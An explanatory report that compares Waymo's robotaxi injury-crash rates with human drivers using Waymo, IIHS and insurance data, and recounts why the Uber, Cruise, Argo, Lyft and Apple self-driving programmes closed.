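In the cities where it operates, Waymo's driverless fleet has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The company puts the reduction at 82%, and IIHS, using an older and smaller set of crashes, found 81%. The close match is partly luck, because the two used very different rates for human drivers, but Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human rate even on the least favourable combination of their figures. It is too early to say whether its cars are also involved in fewer deaths. No other company has published enough data to calculate a reliable crash rate.

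### How to compare a robotaxi with human drivers

Most of the evidence comes from crash reports required by the Standing General Order, a federal rule that NHTSA issued in June 2021, mainly to find defects. Companies must report certain crashes if an automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The rule covers Level 2 systems as well as the higher levels, according to *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026). At first companies had to report any physical contact. Since 16 June 2025 the damage threshold has been closer to the one for human drivers, and Waymo (2025) describes how it accounted for the change in its own figures.

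A raw count of these reports would make driverless cars look much worse than they are. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report such bumps. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes that only damage property, and 32% of those that injure someone, are never reported to police. Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments, and raises the human injury-crash rate by 47% to allow for the unreported 32% (1 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.47). It makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so its human rates for those are probably a little low.

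The comparison also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. A robotaxi company knows only its own cars' miles, so it can calculate only the second rate. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing robotaxis with the 1.9 figure would make them look nearly 80% worse than they are. All the rates below count crashed vehicles.

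Waymo takes its human crash data from the counties where it operates, leaves out motorways, and weights the data by where its cars drive. For example, suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. They average 2.8 crashes per million miles. The right benchmark for a robotaxi fleet that drives half its miles in the centre is 4, the rate human drivers would average with the same mix.

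Waymo cannot adjust the weighting for the time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night, because the figures for human mileage are annual averages. The human drivers in the comparison drove in the same areas as Waymo's cars, so Quartz (2026) overstated the match when it described them as travelling "identical routes".

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

The table gives crashes per million miles from the start of driverless service to June 2026.

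| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious-injury crashes, Waymo | Serious-injury crashes, human drivers | All injury crashes, Waymo | All injury crashes, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
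| All five | 271.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo's headline result is 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles. The human rate of 0.21 per million miles gives about 57 crashes, or 58 using the unrounded rate, which leaves three for Waymo. Its percentages for each city imply that one of the three was in the Phoenix area and two were in San Francisco.

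The percentage is imprecise because it is based on only three crashes. If human drivers would have had exactly 58, a standard 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. The result doesn't depend on the benchmark for San Francisco, which accounts for more than half of the 58. In the other cities, Waymo had one serious-injury crash where human drivers would have had about 25. The zero for Atlanta is much weaker evidence, because human drivers would have had only about two serious-injury crashes there, and a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have none about one time in seven.

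For injury crashes of any severity the numbers are large enough that chance hardly matters. Waymo had about 183, and human drivers would have had about 1,024. The reduction varies a great deal by type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
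| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of the remaining crashes, and software can do little about a driver who runs into the back of a stopped car. Waymo still counts these crashes because it ignores fault on both sides of the comparison. A federal report from June 2026, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, describes a Waymo that was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, when a speeding SUV hit it from behind. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. If the police record an injury like that as incapacitating, the crash counts against Waymo.

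In 2025, the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious recent crashes to assess who was at fault. The crash that was arguably most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a mechanical failure rather than a software mistake. A front wheel came off a car in Austin, and a passenger suffered a minor injury.

### What IIHS found

To account for unreported crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, reduced the driverless figures instead of raising the human ones. They read the companies' descriptions of every crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person in an ordinary car would have reported it to the police. If no two of them agreed, all three discussed the case. Of 736 crashes on public roads, they judged that 80 would have been reported and 79 might have been, and they counted both groups. Waymo's cars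 had 64 of these 159 crashes while driverless.

| City | Waymo crashes | Crashes per million miles, Waymo | Crashes per million miles, human drivers | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
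| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Overall, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. The human average gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drive the most, but weighting each city by the miles Waymo drove there gives a similar figure, 67%.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but its cars had driven too few driverless miles there for a meaningful comparison. Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

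The 35% reduction in San Francisco is much smaller than those in Phoenix and Los Angeles, and with only 25 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 58%. The human benchmark partly explains the smaller reduction. Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, while the IIHS figure for human drivers covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and surrounding places where driving is easier on average. In Phoenix the bias may go the other way, because Arizona counts crashes with as little as $300 of damage, while California starts at $1,000. Counts of injury crashes depend less on such thresholds, and Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

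Teoh and colleagues also found that, in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended the other vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended 40% less often, although with only 13 such crashes that difference could be chance. These figures give little support to some people's suspicion that robotaxis get hit because they brake abruptly. The researchers thought a Waymo was probably the main contributor to five of the 64 crashes and possibly to another five.

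### Insurance claims

The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers using liability claims instead of police reports. People bring these claims against whoever they hold responsible for their losses. Waymo reports that over 25 million driverless miles, its cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. An earlier study of 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims.

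These reductions are larger than those in the police data, as expected. A driver who hits a Waymo at a red light has no good claim against the company, so the method excludes many crashes that other people cause. This makes it a better measure of how well the cars drive than the crash rates, which measure how often people get hurt around them.

### Why the estimates differ

IIHS and Waymo found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, even though they used very different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, IIHS put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo put it at 6.71, more than five times as high.

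The correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of the difference. Without it, Waymo's figure would be about 4.6. The rest probably comes mainly from geography, since Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the busiest parts of the city, while IIHS's covers the whole region. The two benchmarks also cover different years.

Waymo's injury rate also differs between the studies. For San Francisco, it is 0.67 in the company's figures and 0.31 in IIHS's, because IIHS left out minor cases, such as someone who complained of pain and then left the scene. Each study therefore defined injuries about as broadly for Waymo as for human drivers, and the ratios came out similar.

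Waymo's broad count of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across all five areas is 55% below even IIHS's narrow human rate of 1.49. In San Francisco, the gap is 47%. This comparison doesn't rely on Waymo's benchmark, and it is biased against the company because it includes injuries for Waymo that it would miss for human drivers. It therefore gives a rough lower limit on the reduction in injury crashes, and suggests that the true reduction is large even if 82% is too high.

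### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's researchers wrote the main studies, chose the methods and had an obvious interest in the result. But they publish the list of crashes they counted and the miles for each location so that others can repeat the calculation, and journals reviewed the methods. IIHS reached a similar result with its own method, but its work was not fully independent of Waymo. Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers and others, and IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage. However, to hide a crash rate as high as the human one, Waymo would have had to report 50 million miles when it had driven only about 16 million.

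**Empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate without making its driving better, because they have nobody inside to injure.** Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Six of those 31 involved an injury or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers aboard. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with passengers, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Waymo's rate would then be 66% lower than that of human drivers instead of 75% lower, counting possible injuries for both.

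Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a bigger effect from empty cars using a different measure. Among fairly severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share rose to 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. That does not mean 42% of Waymo's safety advantage disappears, because the gap is in how often a crash injures someone, not how often crashes happen.

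Waymo reasonably replies that airbags in its cars go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down by 82%. A stronger objection is that only miles with a passenger count as useful travel. If Waymo's cars everywhere run without a passenger for about 48% of their miles, as they recently did in California, the company has about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger aboard, which is still 66% below the human rate in its own benchmark.

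The figures leave out motorways because Waymo says it has driven too few miles on them to compare. The human data rightly leave them out too, so the 82% does not describe all driving. In IIHS's data, none of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and nearly half happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Slower crashes do less harm whoever is driving, but IIHS could not adjust for this because neither Waymo's miles nor the human miles are broken down by speed limit. Waymo's comparison also includes little driving in snow, because none of its cities gets much.

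**The average human driver is a low standard**, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo argues, correctly, that this is the right comparison for measuring how its service changes the status quo. The average also includes old cars with poor safety equipment, but this seems to matter little. When the Swiss Re study compared Waymo only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions fell by two percentage points, to 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. No equally good data exist for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

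Professional drivers may be a fairer comparison for driverless taxis. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, has argued from early Californian data that driverless cars crashed more often than human ride-hail drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) supports her claim for Cruise but not for Waymo. In San Francisco, Uber's drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1, and Cruise's had about 59 during its pilot and 64 in its later service. Waymo's figure is based on only 14 crashes in about a million miles, so it shows only that its crash rate was roughly the same as that of Uber's drivers at that stage. These rates are much higher than IIHS's because they include very minor crashes. Cruise's result is a good reason not to treat Waymo's record as evidence about driverless cars in general.

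**A good average safety record can hide a higher risk to some groups.** Koopman requires that no group of road users face a substantially higher risk than before. Waymo appears to meet this requirement for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. IIHS found a cyclist crash rate 19% above the human rate, but that figure is based on three crashes, and the plausible range runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Neither study gives a separate rate for children, who were the victims in Koopman's example.

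### Failures that crash rates miss

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. NHTSA's earlier investigation documented cases in Atlanta and Austin, and Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025. For these cars, a recall can simply mean updating the software across the fleet, and Waymo said every car already had the corrected version by 17 November 2025.

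The update may not have worked. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles, and stated that most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, also reports that the inquiry concerns whether the recall was effective.

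Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so the incidents in which its cars passed stopped school buses have added nothing to its crash rate. They still matter because the law requires drivers to stop for school buses to protect children who may run into the road. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, and without a rate per mile for both, we can't tell whether Waymo's cars do it more often.

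Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. It will appear in the statistics as one injury crash with a pedestrian.

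Some harm involves no contact with a Waymo. In March 2026 a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin for about two minutes during a mass shooting, and The Verge Today points out that such delays rarely show up in the federal data. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes between other vehicles that one of its cars may have helped cause without being touched, for example by stopping in a strange place. Waymo has to leave these out because the police data exclude untouched vehicles too.

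Crash rates also average over every version of the software since 2020, because Waymo would have too few crashes to compare if it separated them by version. As with the disengagement trends, readers can learn little about the latest update from these rates.

### Has anyone shown that the cars cause fewer deaths?

A short calculation shows how many miles a company needs before it can answer this. Suppose a fleet has *r* fatal crashes per mile on average. Its chance of driving one mile without a fatal crash is 1 − *r*, so its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is tiny, that is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). A company with no fatal crashes can rule out the rate *r* with 95% confidence once this chance has fallen to 5%:

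e^(−*rn*) = 0.05

*rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3

*n* ≈ 3/*r*

*Driving to Safety* (2016), the earlier RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Evidence on injuries arrived much sooner because injuries are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation requires only 3.9 million miles without one.

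The rule applies only if there have been no fatal crashes. After one, the requirement rises to about 4.7/*r*, or 435 million miles at the national rate, and after two, to 6.3/*r*, or 578 million. Showing that a fleet is better by a particular amount takes far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a fleet's death rate really was 20% lower than that of human drivers, 5 billion miles would give a 50% chance of proving it better, and 11 billion an 80% chance. If its death rate was only 5% lower, an 80% chance would require 215 billion miles.

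Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance in RAND's best-known example. Reaching that distance doesn't necessarily show whether they are safer than human drivers, because RAND used deaths per mile on all American roads, including motorways. A better benchmark would count vehicles in fatal crashes on the kinds of street where Waymo drives. IIHS's data for human drivers contain 4,895 such vehicles in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower, and human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

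Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It includes them in its serious-injury category, which contains three crashes, so at most three should have been fatal. One could be missing, because Waymo marks a crash as unknown when it has not obtained the police report in time. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, and none about 0.25% of the time. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers is therefore weak if all three crashes were fatal and strong if none were. Even strong evidence would need to be interpreted cautiously, because IIHS's benchmark covers wider areas than Waymo's and faster roads than most of those where its cars have crashed.

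Waymo claims no result on deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles in its areas to detect a statistically significant difference from human drivers. It has published the human benchmarks in advance and plans to run the comparison once its calculations show that a real difference would probably be detectable. This is good practice because a company that tested its data every month could announce success the first time chance produced a favorable result.

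Waymo cites simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make a reduction in deaths plausible. But Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they could test only crashes that human drivers had caused, not new kinds that software might cause.

IIHS found no fatal crashes of Level 4 cars in the federal reports from July 2021 to the end of 2024. At least one person has since died in a crash involving a Waymo. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A comparison that ignores fault would normally include that crash, just as figures for human drivers include those who weren't at fault. With so few deaths,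 one or two such crashes could decide whether the result is statistically significant.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

Researchers can count crashes involving American driverless fleets other than Waymo's, but they lack the mileage data needed to calculate crash rates, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*.

A crash count means little without the number of miles driven. Zoox's cars had 53 crashes in the IIHS data for 2021 to 2024, ten of them possibly police-reportable. If the cars drove about 2.5 million miles in that time, their rate would match that of human drivers. They would be about four times as safe if they drove 10 million miles, and about two and a half times as dangerous if they drove one million. The count also includes both driverless operation and tests with a safety driver.

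Tesla's one million unsupervised miles are far too few for a conclusion. At the average rate in IIHS's data, human drivers would have about four police-reportable crashes in that distance, so Tesla's cars would need to have had none to show with 95% confidence that they were safer. A fair comparison would also need the number of miles driven in each city and the crashes that happened during those miles. The many more miles that Tesla owners have driven under supervision can't substitute for this data.

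Jang compared the kinds of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have, which doesn't require mileage data. The analysis covers 2,450 incidents from every company that files federal reports, although the comparison with human drivers uses only those from 2021 to 2024. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, about one driverless car hit the vehicle ahead for every eight that were hit from behind. Without Waymo, the ratio was about one to seven, though it could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to almost one to two. The other companies' cars may therefore share some of Waymo's strengths. But these comparisons don't measure how often driverless cars crash, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every kind would have the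 same mix.

The reports are also easy to misread. Waymo enters "none" for driver type when a car is driverless, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only "none" for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 incidents from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Counts of towed cars also mislead, because companies tow cars that can't resume driving by themselves even when the damage is slight.

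The Standing General Order doesn't cover crashes in China, so it provides no evidence about the taxis that Baidu and Pony.ai run there. To measure how safe those taxis are, researchers would need each company's total mileage, a crash count with a known reporting threshold, and a human benchmark for the same streets. A comparison with an American benchmark would reflect differences in traffic as well as in drivers.

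Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company with an American fleet to report its mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles reported separately. They also warn that reading each crash description by hand, as they did, will become impossible as the fleets grow.

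## Which programmes closed, and why?

By the end of 2024, Uber, Lyft, Ford, General Motors and Apple had sold or shut down their programmes to build driverless cars. An Uber car had killed a pedestrian, and a car run by GM's subsidiary Cruise had badly injured another. But Uber and GM gave financial reasons for leaving, and Ford's partner Argo AI closed without any comparable crash.

| Programme | What happened | Known cost or size | Reason given |
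|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Sold to Aurora, December 2020 | More than 1,000 staff in 2018 | Uber had promised shareholders a profit |
| Lyft's self-driving division | Sold to a Toyota subsidiary, April 2021 | – | – |
| Argo AI | Closed, October 2022 | $3.6 billion raised; Ford wrote off $2.7 billion | Profits too far off; no new investors |
| Apple's car | Ended, early 2024 | About ten years of work | – |
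| Cruise | GM stopped funding its robotaxis, December 2024 | More than $10 billion in operating losses | Time and money needed to grow; more competition |

Pushing Pixels' *Hindsight 2021* (2021) quotes news of the Uber and Lyft sales but gives no price for either. *The Week* reports the end of Apple's project but not what it cost or why it ended.

The Week reports that the whole industry spent about $100 billion on driverless vehicles from 2010 to 2021. Ford (2022) used a similar figure when it told investors about Argo. McFarland, in *Self-driving cars were supposed to take over the road. What happened?*, attributes a much lower estimate of "more than $10 billion" since 2010 to McKinsey. The higher figure is more plausible, since Cruise alone had lost over $10 billion by 2024. If the total was $100 billion, the money Argo raised and Cruise lost comes to about a seventh of it, although some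 of Cruise's losses came after 2021.

### Uber and the death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. Uber's software was driving the car, a Volvo, with a safety driver at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

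| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
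| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors therefore detected her in plenty of time, but Uber's software failed to predict her path correctly. It based its predictions partly on where an object had already been, but discarded that history whenever it changed the object's label. Each time it relabelled her, it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as if she had just appeared there. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

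The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it did not brake. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. The software did not warn the safety driver during that second. After the wait, it could brake hard only if that would prevent the crash altogether. Braking could no longer do that, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Constant braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, starting when it recognised the emergency, would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph, though real brakes take a moment to build up force.

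The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations suggest that an ordinary safety feature might have saved her life, though they assumed ideal sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result.

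Both kinds of emergency braking were unavailable, so the car depended on its safety driver to avoid Herzberg. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the impact. In a later test, a police officer driving towards a colleague standing in for Herzberg could see the colleague from 637 feet, almost ten seconds away at 45 mph. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

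The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. That ranking is a little generous to Uber. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it, and Uber had evidence that this was happening. Its managers seldom checked the cameras that filmed the drivers, yet they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in less than a year. In autumn 2017 Uber had also removed the second employee from each car, partly so that it could run more cars. It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety.

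Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state a week later. Uber resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two employees in the car. It had changed the software to keep an object's history when the software reclassified it, and to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

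The crash set back Uber's programme, which had been testing in five places at up to 45 mph, and Uber still had to pay for the slower work. Uber kept the programme for another two years before selling it, so the crash did not close it directly. McFarland also mentions a costly lawsuit with Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### Cruise and what it told regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

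Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. It classified the crash as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the car to move out of traffic after one. That response is sensible after a minor collision with another car, but here the woman was under the car, which dragged her 20 feet.

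The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the aftermath for Cruise and GM, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues about the dragging. By the time Cruise began briefing officials that morning, more than 100 employees knew about it. But executives were preoccupied with news stories that blamed Cruise for the first impact. Staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately", even after senior members of the communications team knew this was wrong.

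In their first meetings with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise employees did not mention the dragging. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and wait for questions, but the video froze or went blank because the employee playing it had a poor internet connection at home. Notes from preparing for the NHTSA meeting record that a company lawyer considered the dragging the "biggest issue candidly", so the team understood its importance. Later that day, San Francisco officials saw the same video uninterrupted, noticed the car move a second time and asked about it.

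The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the car's behaviour was a danger to the public and that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. The danger alone might have been enough for a suspension, even if Cruise had told regulators everything at once. Quinn Emanuel described the suspension as a "self-inflicted wound", but Cruise had not asked the firm to judge whether the cars were safe. Within days Cruise paused driverless service in all its cities and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and cut 24% of its staff.

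Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers, and found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise left the dragging of the pedestrian out of its written report the day after the crash and did not correct this in a second report nine days later, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

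Cruise's admission deserves more weight than Quinn Emanuel's finding, because the admission went against Cruise's interests, while the law firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview any regulators. Still, Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video the day after the crash, so the company probably did not expect to hide the dragging for long.

The fines totalled less than GM expected to save in one day by restructuring Cruise. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to settle the criminal case. California's utilities commission fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, and KSFO reports a $1.5 million fine from NHTSA.

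### Why GM stopped paying

GM announced its decision on 10 December 2024, though the California State Assembly's hearing paper dates it to October. GM (2024) blamed the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market, and did not mention the crash. It expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year.

Cruise had been losing large sums long before the crash. According to Michigan Public (2024), it had more than $10 billion in operating losses and less than $500 million in revenue after GM bought control in 2016. Its San Francisco service completed only 416 trips in August 2022. By that autumn, Cruise had lost $1.4 billion for the year (McFarland, 2022), or more than $300,000 per trip at the August rate. Most of the money presumably went on development, so the cost per trip would have fallen quickly as the service grew. But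 Cruise needed permission to expand, and it did not have that in California after October 2023.

A company can survive a suspension. California also took away Pony.ai's permit after its 2021 crash. The company regained permission to test with a safety driver, lost it again, and later moved its operations to China, where it now runs driverless taxis. Cruise had resumed testing in Arizona before GM withdrew. The crash and the poor disclosure probably set Cruise back at least a year, and GM then had to decide whether to keep spending more than $1 billion a year to catch up. Without the crash, GM might have waited longer before withdrawing, but it would still have had to pay for years of expansion.

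### Argo AI, which had no such crash

Bryan Salesky, who had been on Carnegie Mellon's winning team in the 2007 DARPA race, co-founded Argo AI. Ford committed $1 billion to the company in 2017, and Volkswagen later joined as an equal partner. According to Just Auto, Ford expected in 2017 to bring Level 4 technology "broadly to market by 2021".

Argo was making technical progress when it closed. Smart Cities Dive reports that it began a driverless robotaxi service in Miami and Austin in May 2022. Quartz describes driverless cars that carried Argo's own employees, a much smaller achievement. In September Argo announced plans to offer robotaxis in Austin with Lyft. But it had laid off about 150 people in July and could not find new investors. Ford and Volkswagen shut it down on 26 October. The write-off left Ford with a net loss of $827 million for the quarter.

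Ford still believed that Level 4 cars would arrive, but not that they would make money soon enough to justify the cost. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2022), "We won't necessarily have to create that technology ourselves." He also said that profitable driverless cars at scale were "a long way off". Four years later, the largest American fleet has about 4,000 cars, so he was right at least about the scale.

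Other investors had become doubtful. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reports that shares in Aurora, which had bought Uber's unit, had fallen by about 80% that year. Intel had hoped its driving-technology company Mobileye would be valued at $50 billion when it listed, but it was valued at less than half of that.

### Sorting the causes

Safety failures contributed to two of the five closures, Uber's and Cruise's. Both companies also lost the authorities' trust, Cruise partly because it left information out of its reports. Argo lost investors' trust instead. All three had spent heavily for years and earned little from driverless cars.

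The owners still had money when they closed these programmes. GM (2025) reported net income of $6.0 billion for 2024, the year in which it gave up on robotaxis. GM and Ford decided that their money would be better spent on driver assistance, which they could sell immediately in ordinary cars. GM's Super Cruise was already available on more than 20 models. Both companies changed strategy because of the shortage of revenue from self-driving. Lyft and Apple may have reasoned in the same way, but the news reports of their decisions do not establish this.

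Much of the work survived under other names. SiliconANGLE's *Ford- and VW-backed self-driving car startup Argo AI shutting down* (2022) reports that Ford and Volkswagen absorbed parts of Argo and offered jobs to some staff. Cruise said in February 2025 that its taxi service would not return, but GM uses Cruise's technology to improve Super Cruise and still says it is working towards fully autonomous personal cars. Aurora, which took over Uber's unit, focused on trucks because motorways are easier to master than city streets. By December 2024, according to Mathews's *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (2024), Tesla was the only American carmaker still trying to build robotaxis.

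### Could outsiders have predicted the closures?

Nobody outside Uber could have predicted the Tempe crash from the company's earlier crash numbers. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but another vehicle had hit the Uber in 33 of them. The warning signs were the drivers' phone use, the lack of a second employee in the car and the one-second delay before braking. Uber knew about all three, but the public had no regular source of such information.

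Outsiders had more evidence about Cruise, but it conflicted. Cruise's disengagement record was the best in California. But in August 2023, just after the state allowed it to run a paid service day and night, its cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. By then, a careful observer could have expected more trouble with regulators, though not the particular crash or how Cruise handled it. GM's accounts also showed how quickly Cruise was losing money, but not how long GM would accept the losses.

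Argo's closure was the easiest to predict. Ford had missed its 2021 date, and Argo had started to lay people off. But Argo's driverless rides in Miami and Austin and its agreement with Lyft made it look healthy. Apple's programme also looked weak on public evidence, since its test cars disengaged far more often than the leaders' did.

A forecaster could have done reasonably well by predicting that many companies would leave, without predicting which ones. The number of companies permitted to test in California with a safety driver has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36, so at least 22 of the 58, or 38%, no longer have a permit. Some may have moved elsewhere, as Pony.ai did, rather than closed.

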